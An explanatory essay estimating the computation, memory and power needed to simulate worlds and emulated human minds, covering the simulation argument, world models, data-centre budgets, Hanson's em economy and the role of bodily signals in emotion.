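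Recording what a person sees over a lifetime would take less storage than their synapses. *The restless brain* gives a rate of 10⁶ bits a second for signals leaving the retina. At that rate, 16 waking hours would take about 7 gigabytes and eighty years about 210 terabytes, roughly a quarter of the 800 terabytes needed to store 10¹⁴ synapses at 8 bytes each.

Working out what each observation implies for everything else is harder, because each detail the program generates limits what it can generate later. Suppose a woman looks at pond water through a microscope, photographs a microbe and shows the picture to a friend. The program then has to keep the photograph, both memories and the pond consistent. If she returns a week later, the number of microbes should fit the weather in between. If she sends a sample to a laboratory, the microbe's genes should fit those of related species.

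Events that nobody watches also leave traces. Milk goes sour in a closed refrigerator, and a tree grows a narrower ring in a dry summer. The program needs a rule that produces the right result when someone opens the refrigerator, but it doesn't have to follow each molecule of milk. For most household objects, such rules could be simple.

In 2003 Bostrom recognised that devices such as computers are a harder case, because they use unseen microscopic events to produce results that people can check. If an emulated person uses a computer to factor a large number, she can multiply the factors together to check the answer, so the program must give her the correct one. It still has to do the calculation, but it can do so directly on the real hardware without simulating the electrons in her computer's chip. In a later FAQ, Bostrom suggests that whoever runs the simulation could prevent the people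 inside from using too much computing power.

If an observer notices a mistake in the simulation, Bostrom proposes returning to a saved state and rerunning that period, or editing the observer's memories. Both are drastic for an emulated person. Rerunning a period means computing it twice, and the person may already have lived through the discarded version. Editing a memory would require finding every synapse that holds part of it, which nobody can do, and the edited brain would no longer follow only its own internal rules.

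Bostrom also mentions dreams, in which an ordinary brain creates a world that seems real without accurate physics. But dreamers rarely check anything, and writing that keeps changing on a page can seem normal until they wake up. A person who lives in a simulated world for years will be awake for most of that time and could notice such inconsistencies.

Much of this difficulty comes from trying to hide the simulation. An emulated person who knows she is in a simulation could accept that microscopes show nothing below a certain size, much as players accept the edge of a game's map. Her world would not have to withstand investigation by physicists, but it would still have to be stable enough to live in, with writing that stays the same and doors that stay where they were.

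### What simulating everything would cost

The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated the cost of a world with no such shortcuts. He started from a limit in physics on how much information a sphere can contain:

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here I is the information in bits, E is the energy of everything in the sphere (including its mass, by E = mc²), R is the radius, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He then used the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature, which he assumed to be 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space.

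| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information (bits) | Energy to load it once (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The first needs far more energy than the visible universe contains. The second needs about as much as converting all the stars in a globular cluster, with a total mass of about 330,000 Suns, into energy, and roughly the same amount again at every time step. The third needs only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but it would be extremely slow.

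"Low resolution" is still very fine. Vazza based it on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet. The most energetic one detected so far had a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres, and he argued that the simulation needs that resolution everywhere a neutrino might travel. Light crosses this distance in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second needs about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. Vazza's fastest computer, a tiny black hole, performs 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit each second. At one operation per bit per step, a single second on Earth would take:

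2.4 × 10³¹ / (5.6 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ seconds

That is about 1.4 million years. The paper gives 14 million, apparently by mistake. With a colder black hole, the same second takes about 100 million years.

The calculation is a good argument against copying a planet particle by particle. It is a much weaker guide to the computation needed for a world people could live in, because the formula gives the *most* information a region could hold rather than the amount a useful model needs. In earlier work, Vazza found that about 10¹⁷ bits could describe how matter in the visible universe is distributed on large scales and how that distribution changes, compared with the 10¹²⁴ in his table. He replies that a simulation without errors at any scale would need far more, which is true, but nobody inside could check every scale.

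The neutrino requirement has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the program moves each neutrino through the Earth step by step. Physicists inside the simulation would see only their detector's readings, so a program could calculate the chance that a neutrino gets through the rock, draw a random number and write the appropriate reading without simulating the rock.

Vazza accepts that no obvious computing limit prevents simulating one person's brain activity, with everything else as a detailed hallucination. But he argues that once several people share a world and do experiments, their results have to agree, and the model quickly grows into a full Earth. In a commentary in the same journal on *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Edge and Brown (2026) call this step an assertion and say that a shared world needs to be consistent only where someone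 is looking.

Observers can agree without the program simulating everything. If two people measure the same rock, the program can store the first result and give the second person a matching one. But computing only what someone is looking at is not enough, because the program must also keep earlier results, and consequences that nobody has seen yet, consistent with each other. The amount of computation this takes depends on how many experiments people do and how closely they compare them. Neither side of the debate has calculated it.

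### Generating the world with a neural network

A game engine stores the shape and position of every object and calculates how the scene looks. A generative world model is a neural network that works without these stored objects. It produces each image from the previous images and the user's latest action, much as a language model produces the next word from the previous words.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025) describes a model of this kind from Google DeepMind. Given a written description, Genie 3 produces a world that a user can explore in real time at 24 frames a second and 720p (1,280 × 720 pixels). Scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model can recall what a place looked like up to about a minute earlier. Its predecessor, Genie 2, reached only 360p and allowed 10 to 20 seconds of interaction, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds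 Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025).

A 720p frame from Genie 3 has about 920,000 pixels, nearly as many as the fibres in one optic nerve, so its resolution is fairly close to what an emulated person needs. But the pixels are spread evenly, while the eye concentrates its detail at the centre. Touch would also need about 40 updates in the time Genie 3 takes to produce one frame.

Memory is the more serious limitation. A waking day lasts about 960 minutes, and a person who leaves home in the morning expects to find the same kitchen at night. Small errors also build up because each image depends on earlier ones. A world model that no longer has the kitchen in memory will generate a plausible replacement, just as a language model generates a childhood memory that is missing from the diary. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also report that the model often produces legible text only when the description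 includes it, which would make a shelf of readable books hard to simulate.

Genie 3's developers don't say how much computation it uses, so nobody can tell from their account whether it needs less computation than tracing light paths. Genie 3 does save human work, because nobody has to design each tree and building. A user can also change the weather or add a character by typing a sentence.

Combining the two methods looks more promising for a world that has to last. An ordinary database would record that a chipped blue cup is on the table, and a neural network would generate the view of it from where the person is standing. Bostrom suggests something similar, in which generative AI turns a fairly crude model of the surroundings into plausible sensations. The database would also let two people see the same cup. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list interactions between several independent agents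 in a shared world as an unsolved research problem.

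## What would thousands of people in one world cost?

A thousand language-model agents in a text-only world could in theory share a couple of chips. A thousand emulated people with spiking-network brains would need about 91 percent of the peak speed of one of the world's largest data centres, and perhaps nine times its memory. Almost all of the difference comes from simulating the minds, because rendering a realistic view of the world takes the same computation for either kind of mind.

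### A budget for 1,000 people

The budget below uses the estimates from earlier sections and a speed ratio of 1, which means that simulated time passes as fast as outside time. At a ratio of 10, people would live ten years in each outside year. A convincing world takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per person, nearly all of it for rendering. Simulating each person's mind takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for a language-model agent, 10¹⁵ for a population model of a brain, 10¹⁸ for a spiking network and 10²² for an electrophysiological model.

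| Type of mind | 1,000 minds (FLOP/s) | World and senses (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) | World compared with mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 250 times as much |
| Population model | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | Half as much |
| Spiking network | 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10²¹ | A two-thousandth |
| Electrophysiology | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ | A twenty-millionth |

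The best way to reduce computation therefore depends on the kind of mind being simulated. With language-model agents, the scenery takes up almost all the computation, and replacing it with text cuts the total from 5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With spiking networks, halving the computation for the world would cut the total by only one part in 4,000, so there would be little reason to make the world crude.

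The population model is the only brain model in the table that needs about as much computation as the simulated world. It may also be the least useful, since it probably loses what is specific to one person.

### Machines, memory and power

TOP500's supercomputer ranking *November 2025* (2025) lists El Capitan, the American machine described earlier, at a measured speed of 1.809 exaFLOP/s, slightly above the older figure of 1.74. It draws 29.7 megawatts. LineShine has since overtaken it, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s at 42.2 megawatts in TOP500's June list (2026).

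Data centres for AI are much larger. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, ranks first a site at New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware in November 2026. Colossus 2, the successor to the Colossus cluster, is second with about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates these figures from evidence such as satellite images and permits, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 1.112 million Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35.8 billion.

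These speeds use different number formats. The supercomputer ranking tests machines on 64-bit numbers, while Epoch AI compares AI chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which are much less precise. Specifications from Nvidia give an H100 34 teraFLOP/s for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits it reaches about 990 teraFLOP/s, and at 8 bits about 1,980, after halving the published figures to remove a bonus for skipping zeros. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit numbers for brain models. In that format, Colossus 2 has a theoretical peak of about:

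1.112 × 10⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

If 16-bit numbers are precise enough for an emulation, the table below overstates how many El Capitans it would need, because El Capitan would also run faster on shorter numbers. The speedup varies a lot between machines. LineShine runs only 3.6 times as fast when it mixes in less precise numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

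| 1,000 people with a rendered world | El Capitans | Colossus 2s | Power (megawatts) | Hardware cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 0.28 | 0.0005 | 0.4 | $16,000 |
| Population models | 0.83 | 0.0014 | 1.3 | $49,000 |
| Spiking networks | 550 | 0.91 | 860 | $33 million |
| Electrophysiology | 5.5 million | 9,100 | 8.6 million | $330 billion |

The last two columns assume that the hardware has the efficiency and price of Colossus 2 and that the programs use its full theoretical speed. An agent in a text world instead of a rendered one would need about $65 of hardware. At El Capitan's efficiency, the power would be about 19 times higher, and the spiking networks would need 16 gigawatts, slightly more than the 15.7 gigawatts Epoch AI counts across 99 AI data centres.

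For 10,000 people, the totals are ten times larger. The agents would still need only half a percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and the population models 1.4 percent. The spiking networks would need nine data centres of that size. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site could match those nine in under two years. But the largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, expected in January 2028, would have only 3.3 times the capacity of Colossus 2.

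Real brain simulations also run far below a machine's peak speed. CerebroSim reached about 1.1 percent of its machine's peak. If the 1,000 spiking networks were no more efficient, they would need more than 80 data centres like Colossus 2.

Memory is the main limit for population models and spiking networks. A population model needs 50 terabytes, so 1,000 of them need 50,000, about nine times as much as El Capitan has. El Capitan is fast enough for about 1,200 such people but has memory for only 108. A spiking network with 10¹⁴ synapses at 8 bytes each needs 800 terabytes, or 800,000 for 1,000 people. With 80 gigabytes each, 1.112 million H100s would have 89,000 terabytes, enough for 111 people. Colossus 2 uses newer chips that probably hold somewhat more. At the electrophysiology level, speed is the main limit. Models of 1,000 people would fit in the memory of about 1,900 El Capitans but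 would need the speed of 5.5 million.

Language-model agents each need very little memory, because 1,000 of them can share one 200-gigabyte model. Each agent adds only its prompt and the intermediate results the computer keeps while processing it.

In an actual run, Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes to hold one spiking whole-brain model in memory, so the machine could hold four. A thousand models would take 250 LineShines, which would draw about 10.6 gigawatts. These models cannot learn, so emulations would probably need more.

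### What people in one world can share

Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a simulated world around a single physics engine that moves objects and detects collisions. Separate rendering engines on top of it produce the raw data for each sense. When a cup falls off a table, the physics engine computes the fall once, however many people are watching. But each of them sees it from a different place, so the program has to render it once per observer.

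Sharing the physics does not reduce the total by much, since rendering makes up most of the world's computation. People in the same room can also share some of the rendering. The light on a matt wall looks the same from every direction, so the program can compute it once for everyone, but the reflections in a window depend on where each viewer is standing. Sound is easier to share. The exact method described earlier takes 480 teraFLOP/s for a classroom, which is only 16 teraFLOP/s per person in a class of thirty.

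The surroundings therefore take less computation per person in a crowd, but a crowd also creates more encounters. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people have 499,500 possible encounters and 10,000 people have about 50 million, roughly a hundred times as many.

For emulated people, this growth is manageable. If a body has 300 independent movements and the program records each one in 4 bytes, 30 times a second, describing one person's movements takes 36 kilobytes a second. If the computers sent everyone's movements to everyone else, they would have to deliver about 36 gigabytes a second for 1,000 people and 3.6 terabytes for 10,000. Each LineShine node has a network connection of 200 gigabytes a second, so 18 nodes could handle the traffic for 10,000 people. The traffic inside a single spiking brain, with 10¹⁵ spike deliveries a second, is far heavier. Engineers could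 therefore put each brain on its own tightly connected machine and link the machines with much slower connections.

Crowds are a bigger problem for language-model agents, because an agent has to read whatever it hears. Suppose 1,000 agents with models of 100 billion active parameters are in one hall, each writes ten tokens a second, and each reads what all the others say. Every agent then processes 10,000 tokens a second:

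2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

That is 1,000 times as much computation as writing alone, and four times as much as rendering the hall. All the agents together need 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and 10,000 agents would need 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The usual remedy is to let agents interact only with their neighbours. The program divides the world into squares and checks each agent only against those in the same square and the eight around it. If each agent hears five neighbours, it processes 60 tokens a second, and the total computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. People can't make out a thousand simultaneous conversations anyway, so limiting agents to nearby ones loses little. The method works less well for sight, since someone on a hill can see a whole town, but distant figures need very little detail.

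### When everyone goes to the same place

Limiting interactions to neighbours doesn't reduce computation if everyone crowds into the same square. Many online games avoid this by making several copies of a popular place and dividing the players among them. Two friends can then stand in the same market square and be unable to see each other. This would be strange in a society, because a public meeting would split into several whenever it became popular.

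*EVE Online*, a space game from the Icelandic company CCP Games, puts nearly all its players in one universe. When a battle overloads the server for a star system, the game can slow time there to 10 percent of normal speed, which gives the server ten times as long to process each second of the battle. At that speed, an hour of fighting in the game takes players ten hours. In October 2020, more than 6,500 players fought in one star system at the same time.

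The players find this tedious because their own brains keep running at the usual speed. Emulated people would not notice if the program slowed their brains and their surroundings together. A busy festival could take a week of outside time while everyone there experienced one ordinary evening.

The simulated people would notice a slowdown afterwards if it affected only part of their world. If a town square ran at 10 percent of normal speed for ten hours, the people in it would live through one hour and return to families who had lived through ten. The operator could keep everyone's clocks in agreement by slowing the whole world to match its busiest place, but then one crowded concert would delay thousands of people's communication with the outside.

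### Speed and distance

Raising the speed ratio multiplies the computation needed per outside second. A thousand spiking-network people at a ratio of 1,000 would need 10²⁴ FLOP/s, or about 910 data centres like Colossus 2. The computation per *simulated* year and the memory stay the same. The simulated world has to speed up by the same ratio, so 30 images a second become 30,000 per outside second.

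A higher ratio also makes outside distances feel longer. If people can tolerate a delay of t seconds in their own time, a signal has only t/r seconds of outside time to arrive, where r is the speed ratio. With light moving at c, it can travel at most:

d = c × t / r

For a delay of 100 simulated milliseconds, this gives:

| Speed ratio | Outside time for one simulated year | Outside time for the delay | Distance light travels |
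|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 100 milliseconds | 30,000 km |
| 10 | 37 days | 10 milliseconds | 3,000 km |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 0.1 milliseconds | 30 km |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 0.0001 milliseconds | 30 metres |

These are one-way distances in a vacuum. If the 100 milliseconds have to include the reply, the distance halves, and optical fibre reduces it by about another third. At a ratio of 1,000, people would need to run on computers within about 10 kilometres of each other to talk without a longer delay, though they could still send letters anywhere. Talking to someone outside would be impractical, because a sentence that took two seconds to say would last 33 minutes for the person inside.

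Signalling within the brain sets a stricter limit than conversation does. At a ratio of 1,000, a spike that takes one simulated millisecond to reach its target has to arrive in one microsecond of outside time. Light travels 300 metres in that time, but network equipment adds delay. Feng and colleagues give 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, so the spike would be late after crossing one link. Connections with longer delays leave more time, but engineers would have to keep closely connected neurons on the same chip or very near each other. The simulated patch of cortex described earlier already slowed down when its developers spread it over more chips.

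### Hanson's economy of fast minds

The economist Robin Hanson built a detailed forecast around these limits in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He imagines an economy in which companies can copy emulated people, or "ems", as easily as other software, so the supply of skilled workers grows until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware that runs them. Most ems work and relax in virtual reality, which he thinks takes little computation compared with running their brains. The budget above supports this for spiking networks and more detailed models, but not for a population model.

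Hanson expects the cost of an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because many parts of a brain can be computed at the same time. Doubling the hardware then doubles the speed. A company that needs 1,000 years of work can spend a year running either 1,000 ems at human speed or one em at 1,000 times human speed, for about the same amount of processing. The single em gains 1,000 years of experience on the project and avoids the coordination that 1,000 copies would need. Hanson thinks typical ems would run about 1,000 times faster than humans.

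Hanson therefore expects a few very dense cities. Ems who work together need short communication delays, so their computers have to be close together. The fastest ems benefit most from being in the centre, where land, power and cooling are expensive. He also expects ems to group themselves by speed, since two people can hold a normal conversation only if they run at the same rate. Managers may run faster than the people they supervise, and retired ems can live cheaply by running slowly.

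The proportional rule fails at both ends of the range. Suppose it costs M a year to keep a brain in memory and P a year to run it at a ratio of 1. At a ratio of r, the cost per outside year is M + P × r, and the cost per simulated year is:

M/r + P

If M and P are equal, a simulated year costs 2P at a ratio of 1, 1.1P at a ratio of 10 and 11P at a ratio of 0.1. Running a person slowly costs less per outside year but more per simulated year, because the person occupies memory for longer. At very high ratios, communication inside the brain limits the speed, and adding chips no longer helps.

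Hanson's reasoning about speed and distance holds up well because it needs little more than the speed of light. His economics depends on emulations being the cheapest way to do the work. But a spiking network takes about half a million times as much computation as a language-model agent. Companies that only wanted the work done would choose language-model agents wherever they were good enough, so fast emulated workers would be valuable mainly for tasks those agents did badly. People might still pay to run emulations for other reasons, such as wanting to go on living.

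### Running slowly and pausing

At a speed ratio of 0.01, the 1,000 spiking-network people need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the computation needed for the environment falls by the same factor. Of the ways to reduce computation, running slowly changes the simulated people's experience least. Their brains go through the same states in the same order, and if the world slows down too, everything appears to them to happen at its usual pace.

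These people give up contact with the outside. At a ratio of 0.01, they live about 3.7 days in each outside year. An eighty-year life takes 8,000 outside years, and somebody has to keep replacing the hardware and paying for electricity throughout. Running slowly doesn't reduce the 800,000 terabytes of memory required, although slower and cheaper memory might do.

Pausing can save memory as well as processing. Suppose 10,000 people take turns and 1,000 of them run at any time. Over an outside year, each person lives 36.5 days, the same as if everyone ran continuously at a ratio of 0.1. But the 9,000 who are waiting can be stored on disk, so the system needs fast memory for only 1,000. At one terabyte a second, copying an 800-terabyte brain into memory takes about 13 minutes, which is reasonable if each turn lasts for weeks.

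The schedule then determines who can meet. If people take turns running in fixed groups, they never meet anyone from another group. Changing the groups solves that, but people still miss whatever happens while they are paused, and may return to find that a friend has moved away or an election is over. Running everyone at the same time, but slowly, avoids both problems and needs more fast memory. For a person who lives alone or in a small fixed group, the two methods hardly differ.

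### Storing copies as differences

If several people began as copies of one person, the program could store the original once and keep only the changes for each copy. Suppose 1 percent of a copy's 10¹⁴ synapses have changed. Each changed synapse needs its 8 bytes of data and about 6 more to record which synapse it is, or 14 terabytes in all. The original and 999 such copies would take:

800 + 999 × 14 ≈ 14,800 terabytes

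Storing them all in full would take 800,000. The advantage of storing only the changes shrinks as the copies have different experiences. It disappears when about 57 percent of the synapses have changed, because storing 14 bytes for each changed synapse then takes as much space as storing 8 bytes for every synapse. Nobody knows how quickly a human emulation would reach that point.

This calculation is too optimistic for copies that are running. In Sandberg and Bostrom's memory estimate, 4 of each synapse's 8 bytes record where the connection goes and the other 4 hold its current state. Two running copies would soon differ in most of their rapidly changing values. They could share the list of connections, but that saves at most half of the memory. The method works much better for archived copies, especially if the fast-changing activity does not have to be kept exactly.

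Storing differences saves no processing, because every copy still has to think its own thoughts. It also saves storage only when the residents are copies of the same person. A thousand unrelated people have different connections, so there is no common original to store. A village of a thousand copies of one person would need much less storage than an ordinary village.

Language-model agents take this method to its limit by sharing every parameter. A 6,500-word interview adds only about 40 kilobytes, so a thousand of them would fit on a compact disc. The interviews are this small only because they leave out so much of each person.

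### Less detail for background people

A designer could run 50 people as spiking networks and fill the rest of the town with 950 language-model agents. This cuts the total from 10²¹ to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than 5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The agents add almost nothing to that total because they need no rendered view of their own, and the program only has to compute how they look and sound to the 50 spiking-network people.

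In his 2003 paper on the simulation argument, Bostrom considered "shadow-people", simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing suspicious. He did not know how much less computation they would need, or whether anything could behave exactly like a human without having experiences. A language-model agent playing a shopkeeper who exchanges a few words with each customer could need half a million times less computation than a spiking network. A spouse or an old friend would be much harder to simulate this way, because the 50 people would notice mistakes that such agents already make in the surveys and economic games described earlier.

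Raising someone's level of detail is harder still. If an emulated woman befriends the shopkeeper, the program cannot switch him to a brain emulation, because he has no brain to load. It would have to find a brain whose memories and habits fit everything he has said, and no known method can do that. Lowering the level of detail is easy to program, but an emulated man who became a language-model agent whenever nobody important was watching would miss those parts of his own life.

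For these reasons, the saving helps much more in a world built for a few people, such as a therapy session or a game, than in a society of 1,000, where no one can be treated as a background character.

### A cheaper network trained on the brain

Once an emulation exists, developers could record what it does and train a smaller neural network to do the same. If this substitute needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain's abilities, 1,000 people and their world would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or roughly one El Capitan instead of 550. The one-off computation needed to create the substitute looks manageable. Running a spiking network for one simulated year to produce training data takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which Colossus 2 could in theory finish in eight hours. Training the substitute would take more computation.

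An emulation is also a much better source of training data than a living brain. Developers can record every neuron, return to a saved state and try a different event, or silence a group of cells and see what changes. They could test the substitute in the same situations.

Even so, the result would be a simulation and not an emulation. It would have far better data than the diary model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, but like that model it could fail in new situations because it has learned patterns and not what causes them. A year of recordings might contain no bereavement, serious illness or new language, and nobody would know whether the substitute would respond to these as the original would.

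Learning is probably the hardest part to copy. The substitute has to match both what the person does now and how experience will change them over decades. Errors would accumulate, and after a few years there might be no original to compare it with unless somebody kept the compute-intensive emulation running. A safer version would replace only parts whose function is well understood, such as the retina or a generic spinal cord.

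### The cost of all human history

Bostrom's 2003 paper also estimated how much computation it would take to simulate every human mind that has ever existed. He assumed 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds in a year:

10¹¹ × 50 × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life

He then multiplied by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. The lower figure matches Moravec's estimate from the retina. The upper one matches Bostrom's own estimate from 1998, which Sandberg and Bostrom list with its inputs: 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. (Those inputs give 2.5 × 10¹⁷.)

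Bostrom gives a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but his inputs multiply to 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, about fifteen times as many. The error doesn't affect his argument, because he compares the total with a planet-mass computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second. That computer would finish 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations in 15 millionths of a second, while Colossus 2 would need about 430 million years.

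The total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate people's surroundings. Bostrom considered the computation for sensory input negligible compared with that for the brain, which is true if a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second but not if it takes 10¹⁴. Rendering a convincing view for everyone who has ever lived, at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, would take 7.5 × 10³⁴ operations, five times the lowest estimate for simulating their minds.

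Simulating brains in more detail raises the total much further. Spiking networks, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per brain, would take 1.5 × 10³⁸ operations. Electrophysiological models would take 1.5 × 10⁴², or a second and a half on the planet-sized computer. If an emulation had to follow every molecule in the brain, the same computer would need about 48 trillion years.

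## What does a living body give that a simulated one may lack?

A living brain constantly receives signals from the muscles, heart, lungs, gut and blood, and its responses change the signals that come next. People can lose some of these feedback loops and still think, feel and describe their lives as happy. Nobody has lost all of them, so there is very little evidence about what a mind without a body would be like.

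Kluger, Berther and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the buzz*, describe interactions between brain and body on timescales from milliseconds to years, and consider the mechanisms largely unexplored. A simulated body would have to supply something for each loop:

| Loop | Typical timescale | What a model would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes and muscle sense | Milliseconds | The stretch and tension of muscles, contact with the skin, a working spinal cord |
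| Heartbeat and breathing | Seconds | A pulse, blood pressure, the movement of the lungs, oxygen and carbon dioxide levels |
| Hormones and hunger | Minutes to hours | Hormone and nutrient levels, the fullness of the stomach |
| Illness and sleep | Hours to days | Immune signals, tiredness that builds up, a daily clock |

### Reflexes and the muscle sense

When someone stumbles, stretch receptors in the leg send signals to the spinal cord, and the muscles contract a few hundredths of a second later, before the person has decided to react. At 30 updates a second, almost the whole reflex would fit between two updates, so a simulated body, like simulated touch, needs more frequent updates.

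At 19, Ian Waterman, a British man known in research papers as IW, lost the sense of where his limbs are. A viral illness destroyed the large nerve fibres that carried touch and muscle sense from below his neck. The nerves to his muscles still worked, but at first he could not make any controlled movement. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* describes how he learned to move again by watching his limbs and planning every action. He has to think even about sitting, and a head cold can force him to bed because he can't concentrate well enough to move. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* reports that he has no stretch reflexes and that relearning movement took him several years.

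Waterman did unusually well. A woman known as GL, who has a similar loss from the mouth down, gave up walking unaided because it demanded too much of her, according to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*. A third patient, GO, could tap his fingers and trace shapes while he watched his hand, but *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* reports that he lost the ability after about 30 seconds without seeing it.

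These cases are a little less clear-cut than they first seemed. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* notes that later tests found Waterman's senses of pain and deep touch impaired, though early accounts describe his sense of pain as normal. By age 65 he used a wheelchair, as did GL.

An emulated person without muscle sense would probably be like Waterman in the first days of his illness, able to think but not to control a body. His recovery shows that sight can partly replace the missing signals, but only with constant attention. There is little reason to impose this on anyone, since a simulated skeleton already contains the position of every joint.

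### Heartbeat and breathing

*Interoception* is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature. Some recent definitions also include hormones and the immune system (Ueno, Kimura and colleagues, *Exploring the interplay of interoception in emotion, cognition, and mental health*, 2025).

*Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* explains that the heart and gut generate their own rhythms, while the nervous system generates the breathing rhythm. A brain emulation that included the brainstem might therefore produce breathing commands on its own. The program would still have to supply a heartbeat and lungs that respond to those commands.

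An experiment on mice shows that a faster heartbeat can change behaviour. Fear makes the heart race, so seeing them together does not show whether a racing heart also causes fear. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) controlled the heart directly. They used a virus to give heart muscle cells a light-sensitive protein, then put a vest on each mouse with a small light that shone through the skin. The light drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second out of every two.

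The effect depended on whether the mice faced any danger:

- Mice could choose between two sides of a box, one of which triggered the pacing. They spent equal time on both, so the fast heartbeat was apparently not unpleasant in itself.
- In a raised maze with open and enclosed arms, 16 paced mice spent less time in the open arms than 16 controls.
- Thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. With no risk of a shock, eight paced mice pressed about as often as eight controls. When one press in ten brought a mild shock, the paced mice slowed down and three of them stopped before finishing the session. The controls slowed down only when the risk reached 30 percent.

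Pacing at 660 beats a minute, within a mouse's normal range, made no difference in the maze. Suppressing the posterior insula, a brain region that processes signals from the organs, weakened the effect of the faster pacing.

If human hearts work similarly, simulating ordinary fear would require a pulse that speeds up with danger and a brain that receives the change, not just a steady pulse. But avoiding an open space doesn't show what a mouse feels. The pacing also briefly lowered the mice's blood pressure, so they may have responded to that as well as to the heartbeat.

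Breathing may affect fear in a different way. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* links a brain rhythm driven by breathing to how long a frightened animal stays frozen, but not to whether it freezes.

### Does emotion need the body?

In the nineteenth century, William James and Carl Lange proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. On this theory, a person sees a bear, their heart pounds, and sensing the pounding produces the feeling of fear. If the theory is right, cutting off signals from the body should weaken emotion.

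People with spinal cord injuries provide a partial test of whether bodily signals contribute to emotion. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a comparison between healthy people and people with complete injuries. The injured group recognised emotions in faces normally, but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations* acknowledges that other studies of spinal injuries have found no clear change in emotion.

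Neither result settles the matter, because a spinal injury does not block every signal from the body to the brain. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. The injury can also make the nerves that prepare the body for danger overreactive once the brain no longer controls them, as *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* describes. A change in emotion could come from these abnormal reactions instead of from missing signals.

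Evidence from the face counts against a strong version of James's theory. Gizmodo's interview with Sandberg about virtual bodies cites a 1988 experiment in which holding a pen between the teeth, which forces a smile, made people happier. But *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* points to many failed attempts to repeat such findings, and reports that people with facial paralysis have normal emotions. The brain also has to judge an event before the body reacts to it, and the neuroscientist Rolls objects in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that the theory doesn't explain why some events make people run away and others do not.

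The mouse experiment suggests a middle position, in which the brain judges the danger and signals from the body strengthen the response. Sandberg told Gizmodo that leaving out the fluttering in the stomach would change how fear feels to an emulated person, but he did not claim that it would remove the fear.

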